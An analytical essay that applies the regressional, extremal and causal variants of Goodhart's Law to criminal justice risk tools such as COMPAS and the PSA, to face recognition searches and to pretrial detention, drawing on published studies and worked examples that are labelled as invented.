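An unfavourable finding can be equally fragile. The researchers built their own score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it failed the test badly. It would pass if 1,001 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested, which would be 6.9 per cent of all white reoffenders, arrested or not.

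Fogliato and colleagues also reconsider the idea that COMPAS's unequal error rates merely reflect unequal rates of reoffending. Suppose that white defendants really reoffended at the 51 per cent rate recorded for black defendants, rather than at their own recorded 39 per cent, so that about 295 of the 2,454 white defendants are hidden recidivists. The effect depends on their scores:

| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
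|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% |
| White, if hidden recidivists score like people who were not rearrested | 23% | 54% |
| White, if hidden recidivists score like people who were rearrested | 16% | 48% |

If the groups offended at equal rates, one gap would stay the same and the other would widen. The researchers show that no way of distributing the hidden recidivists narrows both gaps at once. Equal base rates would therefore not clear COMPAS, though this doesn't establish how many hidden recidivists exist.

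Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) roughly estimated the size of the problem in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. They calculated four risk scores, including the PSA's two arrest scores, for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. None uses race as an input. Among Black and White people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records, Black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8 per cent of the scale. The researchers then used national surveys to estimate how many offences had not led to arrest, and added simulated offences to people's records. Among people whose expanded records were similar, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 per cent. These larger figures depend on simulated offences and on applying national rates to one county, so they are better evidence of the direction of the error than of its exact size.

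### When a useful feature makes the forecast worse

If the share of offences that lead to arrest varies by neighbourhood, adding neighbourhood to a risk tool can make it worse at predicting crime. Suppose two men were each arrested twice last year. Police make an arrest for half of all offences where the first man lives and a quarter where the second lives, so the first probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. If men like them average six offences a year in both places, and people tend to move halfway back towards the average, the first man will commit about five offences next year and the second about seven. But police will arrest the first man about 2.5 times and the second only 1.75 times. A tool that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will therefore rank the first man as the higher risk, even though the second is likely to commit more offences.

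Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this idea into a model:

past offending: B₀ = βZ + u₀

future offending: B₁ = βZ + u₁

past arrests: A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + v₀

future arrests: A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + v₁

Z is how heavily the police patrol a person's neighbourhood, and the u and v terms are random. The two u terms have a covariance of δ, so offending partly persists over time. Every main variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The researchers set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and vary β, the effect of the neighbourhood on offending. A simple tool predicts future arrests from past arrests, while a complex one also uses the neighbourhood.

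If the neighbourhood has no effect on offending (β = 0), the equations give these forecasts:

simple forecast of arrests: 0.22A₀

complex forecast of arrests: 0.08A₀ + 0.37Z

best forecast of crime from the same information: 0.19A₀ − 0.08Z

The sign of the last term has changed. Someone from a heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again, but is less likely to offend than a person with the same record from elsewhere. The cost becomes clear if a court selects the top 5 per cent on each arrest forecast:

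| | Simple tool | Complex tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with future arrests | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Correlation with future crime | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Top 5%: average future arrests | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Top 5%: average future crime | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Top 5%: average intensity of policing | 0.83 | 2.03 |

The complex tool predicts arrests much better than the simple one but is almost useless for predicting crime, because it mostly identifies people who live in heavily policed areas. Its forecasts of crime have a larger squared error than predicting the average for everyone. Leaving out the neighbourhood helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because past arrests also depend on policing. Even the simple tool selects more strongly for policing than for crime.

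The general theorem gives a condition for leaving a feature out. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, X the features already in the tool and Z the candidate feature. A developer should exclude Z if, among people with the same X, the forecast that uses Z has a zero or negative correlation with Y. When the forecast changes linearly with Z, this happens if, among those people, Z correlates with Y′ in one direction and with Y in the other.

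The proof starts from the squared error of a forecast f, which is

E[Y²] + E[f²] − 2E[fY].

Adding Z makes the forecasts vary more, so E[f²] rises. The total error falls only if the extra variation follows the true outcome closely enough to raise E[fY] as well. Under the theorem's condition it does not, so the error grows.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the neighbourhood model, it holds only until β reaches about 0.09, but the simple tool has the lower squared error on crime until β reaches about 0.38, nearly as large as the direct effect of policing on arrests. A mild link between neighbourhood and crime is therefore not enough to justify using neighbourhood as a predictor.

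To apply the theorem, a developer must know how Z relates to Y, and arrest data cannot reveal that. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Their simple tool used age and the number of past arrests, and their complex tool added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The rearrests were real, but the future crimes were simulated. The researchers gave each person a probability of offending equal to

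logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ),

where logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability and Z is 1 for a heavily policed district. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the formula gives 43 per cent outside such districts. Inside one, it gives 31 per cent if ρ is −0.5 and 55 per cent if ρ is 0.5.

The simple tool distinguished simulated offenders from non-offenders better when ρ was negative, and the complex tool did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. This confirms that the effect can arise with realistic arrest records. The county can't use this result to choose a tool, because nobody knows the real value of ρ.

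The same paper has a stronger test from medicine, where a measure closer to the true outcome was available. Some American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, although the aim is to find those with the greatest needs. The test used a public dataset that reproduces the statistical patterns of real patient records. One model predicted costs from 150 features, and another used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size tested, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The effect can therefore occur in realistic data, though health spending and arrests may be flawed measures in different ways.

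### Is this still regressional Goodhart?

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues do not present their theorem as a Goodhart effect, so matching it to a variant is an inference. Policing introduces systematic error into rearrest data, unlike the random error in the simple regressional model, so averaging over more defendants will not remove it.

The failure still has the basic regressional form, because a court that selects on arrest forecasts also selects for whatever besides crime leads to arrests. It also matches Manheim and Garrabrant's case of a regulator that selects on a proxy while ignoring an additional cause of it, which they treat as a worse regressional or extremal error. In the neighbourhood model, that cause is policing. The complex tool includes policing as a variable, but the developer has ignored why it predicts arrests. The example doesn't depend on extreme scores, so "regressional"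 is the better label. The error would become causal if police used the forecasts to direct patrols and so changed the next year's arrests.

A Goodhart effect requires optimisation, not just a biased record. The optimisation happens when a developer searches for features that predict arrests. In the example, that search nearly doubles the correlation with arrests and removes most of the correlation with crime.

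When the error in arrest data is random, adding features helps, and testing against new outcomes gives a fair picture of the tool. If the error is systematic, more features may hurt, and the worse tool will score better in a test against new arrests. Shrinkage does not fix this, because it only adjusts the forecasts to match arrests. The PSA's failure-to-appear score should be less exposed to the problem, since a court knows when somebody misses a hearing, although judges may differ in how readily they issue a warrant.

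### Closer proxies and corrected outcomes

People often reply that tools should predict arrests for violent crime, because these follow offending more closely. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) set out the case for this. The racial mix of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches the mix among people arrested. Several earlier studies found that police arrest Black violent offenders at lower rates than White ones, which counts against the idea that biased arrests explain the high number of Black arrestees. Police also have less discretion over serious violence than over minor offences.

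This is a good answer to the claim that arrests for violence greatly overstate Black offending on average, but a weaker one to the problem of ranking individuals, because a national average can be about right even when Memphis and Nashville differ by a factor of two. Violent rearrests are also much rarer than rearrests in general, so a developer has less data to learn from and the forecasts will be noisier. A court using these forecasts would accept more random error in return for less systematic error. That seems reasonable if the court mainly fears violence, but it should still check how arrest rates vary across the places where it will use the tool.

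Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, propose correcting for bias in the outcome variable, rearrest. They trained models on the COMPAS data and required them to give Black people and others low-risk labels at nearly the same rate. This reduced measured accuracy by 31 per cent for Black people and 5 per cent for everyone else. Critics of such constraints say this loss harms public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that rearrest is a racially biased measure of reoffending, so a model that predicts rearrest less accurately may be no less accurate about crime.

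In the neighbourhood model, the tool that is worse at predicting arrests is better at predicting crime, which supports the logic of that reply. But the study had no measure of true offending, so it could not test whether its constraint improved predictions of crime. The constraint is a good correction only if it matches the size and direction of the bias. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's evidence is strongest for drugs, where Black people make up 29 per cent of arrests and an estimated 12.5 per cent of users. They also argue that the data do not support a higher rate of violent crime among Black people, which is hard to reconcile with the victim reports. Based on the 16-state data, a correction for robbery and assault might even need to go in the opposite direction.

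Equalising labels between groups can move one group relative to another but, like shrinkage, it adds no information about which members of either group will offend.

Better outcome data would address the problem more directly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample, which could show whether a feature helps even if it is too small to train a tool. For crime, even a small sample is difficult to obtain. The FBI's incident data do not identify offenders, so researchers cannot follow a person from one offence to the next. Fogliato and colleagues note that self-report surveys of offending mostly cover young people in particular areas. A developer without such a sample can still test whether a feature helps under a range of assumptions about policing and crime, and leave it out if it helps only under implausible ones.

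## When do legal tools fail at extreme scores or on unfamiliar cases?

Even with a perfect record of every crime, a developer would learn little about kinds of defendants who are scarce in the data. A court looking for its riskiest defendants may pick many such people, which exposes it to extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this problem, model insufficiency and regime change, which require different fixes.

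### Where a trend stops holding

Take an invented population in which a person with k prior arrests, up to ten, has a true chance of rearrest, in per cent, of

10 + 6k − 0.3k².

Each further arrest adds a little less risk than the one before. A developer fits a straight line to data on equal numbers of people with zero, one, two, three and four arrests. The best fit for risk is 10.6 + 4.8k, where k is the number of arrests.

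| Prior arrests | True chance | Forecast | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.6% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 20.8% | 20.2% | −0.6 |
| 4 | 29.2% | 29.8% | 0.6 |
| 7 | 37.3% | 44.2% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 40.0% | 58.6% | 18.6 |

Within the developer's data, the line is never off by more than 0.6 points, so a test on similar people would not reveal a problem. At ten arrests, however, it overstates the risk by almost half. This is model insufficiency, and data on people with longer records would reveal the curve. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

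A change of regime, where the relationship between a measure and its target changes beyond some point, can come from the measuring instrument. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. The PSA has a comparable limit, since its points for violent convictions stop rising at three. A person with three such convictions and a person with twelve get the same points, even if their risks differ.

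Moving a tool to a new county changes the population it scores, but this meets the strict test for extremal Goodhart only if selecting on the score brought in the unfamiliar cases. Reward training can push a language model to the edge of the cases it was trained on by changing the text it writes. A court cannot change defendants' records in that way and can only choose among the people the police bring to it.

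### A rarer crime and an unchanged threshold

Wang and colleagues report that in some jurisdictions using the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data. They conclude that the detention thresholds there are badly miscalibrated and that courts detain too many people.

In an invented example, a county decides to detain anyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of a violent arrest before trial. Its tool flags 60 per cent of the people who would be arrested for violence if released, and 10 per cent of everyone else. A second county, where such arrests are a tenth as common, copies both the tool and the policy of detaining the people it flags.

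| | Original county | New county |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Would be arrested for violence if released | 500 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 30 |
| Other people flagged | 950 | 995 |
| Chance of a violent arrest among flagged people | 24% | 2.9% |
| Other people detained for each violent arrest prevented | 3.2 | 33 |

In the original county, the policy meets the standard because 24 per cent exceeds 20 per cent. In the new county, the flag doesn't justify detaining anyone, yet the court detains 1,025 people.

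The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A flag is six times as common among people who would be arrested for violence as among the rest, so it multiplies the odds of such an arrest by six. In the original county, the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.32, a probability of 24 per cent. In the new county, they rise from 0.005 to 0.03, a probability of about 3 per cent. To reach a probability of 20 per cent there, a court would need evidence that multiplied the odds by 50.

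The measure of quality that researchers mostly report, the area under the curve (AUC), would not reveal any of this. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented tool's AUC is 0.75 in both counties. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and they note that very few validation studies report calibration. Simple accuracy is even less helpful, because it rises from 88.5 per cent in the original county to 89.9 per cent in the new one, where a tool that never flagged anybody would reach 99.5 per cent.

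None of this is extremal Goodhart, because the new county had less violence before anyone looked at a score, and the flagged group's rate would be 2.9 per cent even if the court released everyone.

### The PSA in three places

The evidence from real courts is less clear-cut. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* compares the PSA's training data with results from two states and from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago.

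| | Group | New violent arrests or charges | Share of all defendants released |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA training data | Highest score for violence | 7% | – |
| Kentucky, 2013–14 | Flagged for violence | 3% | 69% |
| Cook County, October 2017 to December 2018 | Flagged for violence | Under 1% | 84% |
| New Jersey, 2018 | Highest risk category | 14% | 96% |

The Appeal says Cook County's rate was more than ten times lower than the one in the training materials, but the rounded figures support only a factor of at least seven. The figures also cover flagged people, while Wang and colleagues' claim is about the base rate in the whole population. For new offences of any kind, the gap in the highest-scoring group was smaller, at 24 per cent in Cook County against 55 per cent in the training data.

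Cook County may have problems besides a lower base rate. Sharlyn Grace, who directed a Chicago bail fund, pointed out that about 1 per cent of flagged people were arrested for a new violent offence, compared with half of 1 per cent of the others. Flagged people therefore had about twice the risk, but it was still very small. Cook County also counted charges, while the training data counted arrests. More than half of the county's high-risk defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended. If judges released the safest high-risk defendants, the figure of under 1 per cent understates the whole group's risk.

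A spokesman for the New Jersey courts suggested that differences in release rates may explain part of the variation. A court that releases nearly everyone will release more dangerous people. This explanation fits New Jersey, but Cook County released a larger share of defendants than Kentucky and still recorded less violence among those it flagged. The comparison suggests that a tool moved to a new jurisdiction can overestimate or underestimate risk. A New Jersey court that relied on the 7 per cent figure might have underestimated it.

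Sandra Mayson, a law professor whose work The Appeal describes, argues that courts should require the same level of danger to detain an accused person as to detain anyone else. If a 3 per cent risk of violence would not justify locking up a person who faces no charge, she reasons, it cannot justify pretrial detention either.

### The Ohio tool and its small sample

Wang and colleagues' other example is the Ohio Risk Assessment System. Its developers built and validated it on a small sample of Ohio defendants, and courts across the country now use it. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* lists it, the PSA and a Virginia tool as the three most common pretrial instruments. Agencies like such ready-made tools because many have only five to ten items and cost little to administer.

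National use is again a change of population, and it fails the strict test for the same reason as the PSA in Cook County. A small sample can also cause errors in the population where a tool was developed. Suppose a developer has data on 400 defendants, of whom 20 fall in the top band and six of those are rearrested. A court that detains only the top band is relying on those 20 people, whose observed rearrest rate is 30 per cent, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 52 per cent.

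If the estimate is only noisy, the true rate could be higher or lower, and the problem is ordinary sampling error. It becomes extremal Goodhart if the developer filled the gap by extending a trend from the lower bands, as in the straight-line example, and the court's preference for high scores leads it to cases where the trend fails. Manheim and Garrabrant include a shortage of observations among the causes of model insufficiency. The Ohio tool could therefore meet the strict test even inside Ohio, though this is an inference from its sample size, not an observed failure.

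### Bail reform and old data

A tool can also face unfamiliar cases in its own county when conditions there change. Logan Koepke and David Robinson argued in *Danger Ahead* (2018), a law review article, that bail reform changes the conditions under which people await trial, so data from before the reform may overstate the risk of releasing them now. Koepke, a policy analyst at the research group Upturn, calls the results "zombie predictions". The Appeal gives the example of text messages that remind defendants of their hearings. Studies have found that these can cut missed court dates by as much as 25 per cent. If reminders had that effect on everyone, a group forecast to miss 20 per cent of its hearings would miss only 15 per cent.

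The argument is sound for reminders. But if a reform releases people whom earlier courts would have detained, scores may understate the risk some of them pose, because the old data on released defendants contain few people like them.

We can't tell from Cook County's figures which effect is larger. The county's chief judge ordered judges to impose the least restrictive conditions from September 2017, and the figures begin the following month. The gap between them and the PSA's training data therefore combines differences in place and time. Cook County Circuit Court's *Loyola study confirms that bail reforms increase equal justice* reports an evaluation which concluded that the reforms did not increase crime. That counts against the worry that the newly released people were much more dangerous, but it isn't evidence that risk fell, which is what would support Koepke and Robinson's argument.

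The variant of Goodhart's Law depends on who or what changed the conditions. If a legislature orders court-date reminders for everyone, the failure comes from a change in the population over time. If a court sends reminders only to people with high scores, its own action makes the forecast inaccurate, and the effect is causal.

One version does pass the strict test. Suppose that among 100 people with low scores, earlier judges released 80 and detained 20 because of something the formula does not include, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Eight of the 80 reoffended, so the rate in the developer's data is 10 per cent. The other 20 would have reoffended at a rate of 30 per cent, but nobody observed this because they were detained. If a new court releases all 100 because their scores are low, 14 reoffend. Selecting on the score brought the unfamiliar 20 into the released group. Their scores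 are not extreme, but Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires only that selection reach a region where the old relationship fails.

### Face recognition searches

In a face recognition search, police use software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a gallery of stored photographs, and the software gives each comparison a similarity score. The goal is to identify the suspect, and similarity is the proxy. The selection pressure is the number of faces searched, which is easy to count.

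Suppose that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N innocent people reaches the threshold is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

For the last row of the table, we also assume that the culprit is in the gallery half the time and that, when he is, the software finds him in nine out of ten searches.

| | 100,000 faces | 1 million faces | 10 million faces |
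|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent matches expected per search | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one innocent match | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Share of all matches that are correct | 82% | 31% | 4% |

The software is the same in all three columns. An officer who hears "one in a million" and treats a match as near certain has confused the reliability of a single comparison with the reliability of a search. A larger gallery also lowers the base rate, because it adds innocent people but still contains at most one culprit.

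This failure looks regressional, because the error rate for each pair of strangers is exactly what the tester measured and the search picks out the largest errors. Those errors grow slowly with the size of the gallery. If strangers' scores follow a normal curve, the best innocent score is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the average in a gallery of 100,000, 4.8 in a gallery of one million, and 5.3 in a gallery of ten million. A higher score also remains better evidence than a lower one.

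The argument for the extremal reading is that the top matches may be a different kind of person from those in the test. A test on random strangers will almost never compare two brothers, but a search of a whole state's driving licences may well include the culprit's brother and will tend to rank him near the top. Selecting for similarity has then produced a kind of comparison that the test did not cover, which meets the strict definition. If the software confuses the brothers one time in ten, the culprit's brother adds as many false matches on average as 100,000 strangers.

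The balance between relatives and strangers therefore depends on the size of the gallery. In a small gallery, a single relative can contribute as much to the risk of a false match as everyone else together, while in a gallery of ten million the strangers contribute 100 times as much as the relative. For large searches at this error rate, regressional seems the better label, with an extremal addition from relatives and other close lookalikes. An agency could check this by searching galleries of different sizes for people known to be absent from them. If the failure is regressional, false matches should rise in proportion to gallery size and involve ordinary strangers. If the very highest scores were less reliable than those just below them, that would point to an extremal failure or to heavy-tailed error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives such a reversal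 mathematically for heavy-tailed error.

A false match does the same harm to an innocent person whichever variant of Goodhart's Law caused it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft he had not committed, after a face recognition search linked surveillance footage to his driving licence photograph. One arrest is not enough to identify the variant, because poor footage makes every comparison less reliable, however many photographs are searched.

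Police can offset a larger gallery by raising the match threshold. To keep the expected number of innocent matches at 0.1 among ten million faces, the false match rate must fall to one in 100 million, and the software will then miss more culprits. Asking a witness to confirm the match is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the search returns people who resemble the culprit, and a witness is likely to make the same mistake. Evidence unrelated to the matched person's face, such as his phone's location, would be more useful.

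### What the repairs cost

When a risk tool is moved to a new jurisdiction, the most direct remedy is local validation. The county records what happens to released defendants at each score and compares the results with the forecasts. If only the base rate differs, the county can multiply the odds in every forecast by the local base odds divided by the original base odds. In the two-county example, that multiplier is 0.095, which corrects the flagged group's forecast from 24 per cent to 2.9 per cent. If the flag has also become less informative, as may have happened in Cook County judging by Grace's figures, the developer must estimate the weights again.

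Local testing can also show that a tool ranks cases poorly. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation behind the PSA, replied to The Appeal that the tool works consistently everywhere and that jurisdictions can account for local factors when they choose release conditions. This is fair in principle, since a county can attach mild conditions to a high score, but it must first know what a high score means locally. Matthew DeMichele, who led the Kentucky study, recommended regular recalibration and doubted that many judges know how often defendants in their own courts miss hearings.

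Small counties may have too few cases to measure how often people flagged by a tool are arrested for violence after release. Estimating a 1 per cent rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 people who were flagged and then released. A county that flags 50 people a year and releases half of them would need 60 years, by which time the early records would be useless. Even if it released 50 flagged people and none was arrested for violence, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. Counties can pool their data, but that reintroduces the differences between places. Locally built tools can also become outdated. Philadelphia's district attorney and chief public defender withdrew their support for the city's own tool in 2019, partly because they considered its data stale.

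A court can also limit how much extreme scores count. The PSA's coarse top score for new arrests already does this to some extent, but it also hides any real differences among the people who receive it. Such a limit would not have helped in the two-county example, where the error affected the whole flagged group.

Reporting wider uncertainty is easier, since it needs no new data. The developer of the small-sample tool could give the top band's risk as 15 to 52 per cent instead of 30. A judge who applies a 20 per cent threshold would then have to decide which end of the range to use. Requiring the lower end to exceed the threshold would protect defendants from guesses about unfamiliar cases, but the court would release some people who are as dangerous as the upper end suggests. An interval calculated from the original county's data also doesn't show how far off the estimate could be in a different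 county, because it measures only the uncertainty of sampling from the same population.

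## What happens when a risk score decides who is detained?

A risk score can be accurate for the local population and still go wrong once a court acts on it. This is causal Goodhart. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, his original post on the four variants, Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good AI example of it. He thought most AI did not act in settings where the error could arise, and that the error was easy to avoid in settings where it could.

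Bail looks like a promising example of Goodhart's Law, because courts select people with high risk scores and then detain some of them. But critics of the scores often combine two different complaints. One is that the scores forecast the wrong thing, since a court needs to know what detention would change. The other is that detention itself makes the forecast wrong. Only the second describes a Goodhart effect, because the first would apply even if the court never acted on the forecast.

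### Risk and the effect of bail

A pretrial score estimates the chance of an arrest if the court releases someone. To choose well, the court also needs the chance of an arrest if it does something else. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, consider a choice between release without payment and cash bail, which the defendant may or may not be able to pay. They divide defendants into four groups:

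- *Safe* defendants avoid a new arrest under either decision.
- *Preventable* cases lead to a new arrest only if the court releases the person.
- *Backlash* cases lead to a new arrest only if the court sets bail.
- The remaining defendants, whom the paper calls "hopeless", have a new arrest either way.

A risk score combines the preventable cases with those that end in arrest either way, and doesn't show the proportions. Take two invented groups of 100 defendants:

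| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60 | 50 |
| Preventable | 25 | 5 |
| Backlash | 10 | 20 |
| New arrest either way | 5 | 25 |
| New arrests if the court releases everyone | 30 | 30 |
| New arrests if the court sets bail for everyone | 15 | 45 |

A perfectly calibrated score would give both groups a 30 per cent risk, even though bail would halve the number of new arrests in group A and raise it by half in group B. Predicting the same outcome more accurately would not reveal this difference.

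The objection is weaker when the alternative to release is certain detention until trial. Someone in jail can't be arrested on the street, so detention prevents nearly all the arrests that the score forecasts for that period, and a defendant's risk is roughly the same as the effect of detaining them. Risk and effect differ when the court uses cash bail, supervision or help instead, or when it cares about what happens after the case ends.

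### What detention changes

*The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) studied 380,689 misdemeanour cases filed in Harris County, Texas, between 2008 and 2013. It counted defendants as detained if they had not paid bail within a week of the hearing, and 53 per cent had not. Courts convicted 79 per cent of the detained defendants and 56 per cent of the others. But the detained defendants also had more than twice as many prior misdemeanours on average and faced more serious charges, so a simple comparison of conviction rates cannot settle what effect detention had.

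The researchers therefore compared people with the same bail amount and similar charges, records and neighbourhoods, only some of whom paid. As a check, they used the timing of arrests, which affects how easily a defendant can find bail money. The two methods gave similar results. Detention raised the chance of conviction by 25 per cent and the chance of a jail sentence by 43 per cent. It also more than doubled the average jail sentence, adding nine days. Guilty pleas plausibly explain these effects, because people in jail on minor charges can often go home by pleading guilty in return for probation or time already served.

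Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, used the near-random assignment of cases to bail judges to estimate the effects of detention. Suppose a strict judge detains 60 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one detains 40. If 52.8 of every 100 defendants are convicted under the strict judge and 50 under the lenient one, the 20 extra detentions have led to 2.8 extra convictions, or 14 for every 100 extra people detained.

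The American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) describes a study of more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Pretrial release lowered the chance of a guilty finding by 14 percentage points, mostly through a 10.8-point fall in guilty pleas. Stevenson's *Distortion of Justice* (2016) uses a similar method, but allows for magistrates who are strict about one offence and lenient about another. Its estimate is only 6.6 points, in a population where half of all defendants are convicted. Heaton and colleagues mention studies in New York City and Pittsburgh that also found harmful effects on case outcomes. It therefore seems well established that detention makes conviction more likely, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

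The evidence on crime is less consistent. In a 2016 working paper, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that detention reduced crime and missed hearings before trial but had no detectable effect on future crime. In Harris County, detention also reduced crime at first. But 18 months after the bail hearing, detained defendants had 30 per cent more new felony charges and 20 per cent more new misdemeanour charges than similar defendants who had been released.

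Part of the difference may come from who was in each study. Heaton and colleagues looked only at misdemeanours, where a short stay in jail prevents little crime but can still make someone lose a job or a home. The judge comparison measures the effect on "marginal" defendants, those whom a strict judge would detain and a lenient one would release. It provides little information about defendants every judge would detain, who may include many of the highest scorers. In the Harris County comparison, people who could not raise $500 may differ from those who could in ways that also affect later arrests, though the timing check reduces this concern.

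The economic harm appears substantial. Dobbie and Yang (2021), using the estimates from Philadelphia and Miami, report that detention makes marginal defendants nearly 10 percentage points less likely to have a job. The 2016 working paper suggests that much of this harm comes from the conviction, because it makes formal work harder to find. *The US Pretrial System* (2021), Dobbie and Yang's review of the wider research, concludes that detention does little to reduce crime, and that it reduces missed hearings but not by enough to justify the economic harm.

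Two release programmes had very different results. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. It cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43 per cent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests before trial rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. California's emergency order during the pandemic set bail at zero for most misdemeanours and felonies. The Public Policy Institute of California's *What Happened When California Suspended Bail during COVID* found that the order raised the chance of rearrest within 30 days by 8.2 percentage points.

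The California result is evidence that releasing more people can lead to more arrests soon afterwards. However, a 30-day window captures most of what detention prevents and almost none of the later harm that Heaton and colleagues found. The California order also covered more serious charges than the Kentucky scheme and took effect in very unusual conditions. A court cannot safely use either number to judge whether detention would reduce crime among its own defendants.

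### How detention raises the next score

Detention can affect a defendant's later risk scores because it can make conviction more likely, and risk tools count convictions. Laufer's thesis, *Compounding Injustice* (2020), describes this kind of feedback, in which disadvantage accumulates among people the state has already labelled high risk. It uses evidence from Philadelphia to argue that risk is partly a product of earlier political decisions rather than a fixed trait of the person.

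The PSA's points table shows how it could happen. Imagine a 24-year-old with no record who is arrested for shoplifting, and arrested again for a non-violent offence a year after that case has closed. The second set of scores depends on what happened in the first case:

| First case | New-arrest points | New-arrest score | Missed-hearing points | Missed-hearing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, attended every hearing, charge dismissed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
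| Released, missed one hearing, charge dismissed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Detained, pleaded guilty, received probation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Detained, pleaded guilty, received a jail sentence long enough to count | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A defendant who pleaded guilty to get out of jail may therefore score 3 for new arrest, while someone who behaved the same way but went home after the bail hearing scores 1. If the court treats a 3 more harshly than a 1, it becomes more likely to detain the first defendant again, which may lead to another conviction.

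The table also shows that the feedback can run the other way. Released people can miss a hearing, and a single missed hearing raises that score more than a misdemeanour conviction does. On the estimate from Philadelphia and Miami, detaining 100 marginal defendants leads to about 14 extra convictions, so one detention would leave the conviction items unchanged for most of them. The danger is greater for people whom the police arrest repeatedly, since each arrest can lead to another detention and another conviction.

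If the extra conviction does not reflect a change in behaviour, the new score overstates the person's risk. This is causal Goodhart acting through an intermediary, because convictions carry information about offending and detention adds convictions that are unrelated to offending. But if time in jail makes the person more likely to offend, as the Harris County results suggest it may, the higher score could be accurate.

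### Forecasts that come true

In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) consider the possibility that a high score could lead to imprisonment, and imprisonment to crime. The forecast would then appear correct, even though the person might not have committed a crime if the court had ignored it. They don't claim to have documented such a case.

Suppose a tool gives each of 100 people a 40 per cent risk of reoffending, when only 25 would reoffend if left free. The court imprisons them all, and prison raises the number who later reoffend to 40. A validation study would find the forecast exactly right. To discover that the tool had overstated the risk by 15 percentage points, the court would have to leave a random half of the group free.

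The same process could make an irrelevant trait look useful. In one of Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's examples, earlier judges wrongly believe that men are more likely to reoffend than similar women, so they imprison more men. If prison increases crime, a developer who later studies the records will find that being male predicts reoffending. The strength of that prediction depends on how differently the judges treated the two groups. If everyone starts with a 30 per cent risk, prison adds ten percentage points, and judges imprison half the men and a fifth of the women, then 35 per cent of men and 32 per cent of women reoffend. Even this large sentencing bias produces only a three-point difference in the data. A predictor can therefore be spurious in this way, but prison would need to have very large effects to explain a strong one.

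The argument also depends on scores influencing sentences. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen discuss the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, who was accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. The trial judge cited his high COMPAS scores among the reasons for refusing probation, although the COMPAS report warned against that use. When Loomis challenged this, the trial court replied that it would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen object that the court should have asked whether different scores would have changed the sentence. The objection is fair because a low score might have made the judge reconsider. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS as one factor among many.

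A self-fulfilling forecast is hard to place in the taxonomy. Under Goodhart's Law, the link between proxy and goal should collapse, but here the relationship between scores and recorded crimes may become stronger. The score instead loses its link to what the person would have done if released, which it is meant to estimate, so it seems reasonable to call this causal Goodhart. That label is an inference, and a stricter reader could reject it.

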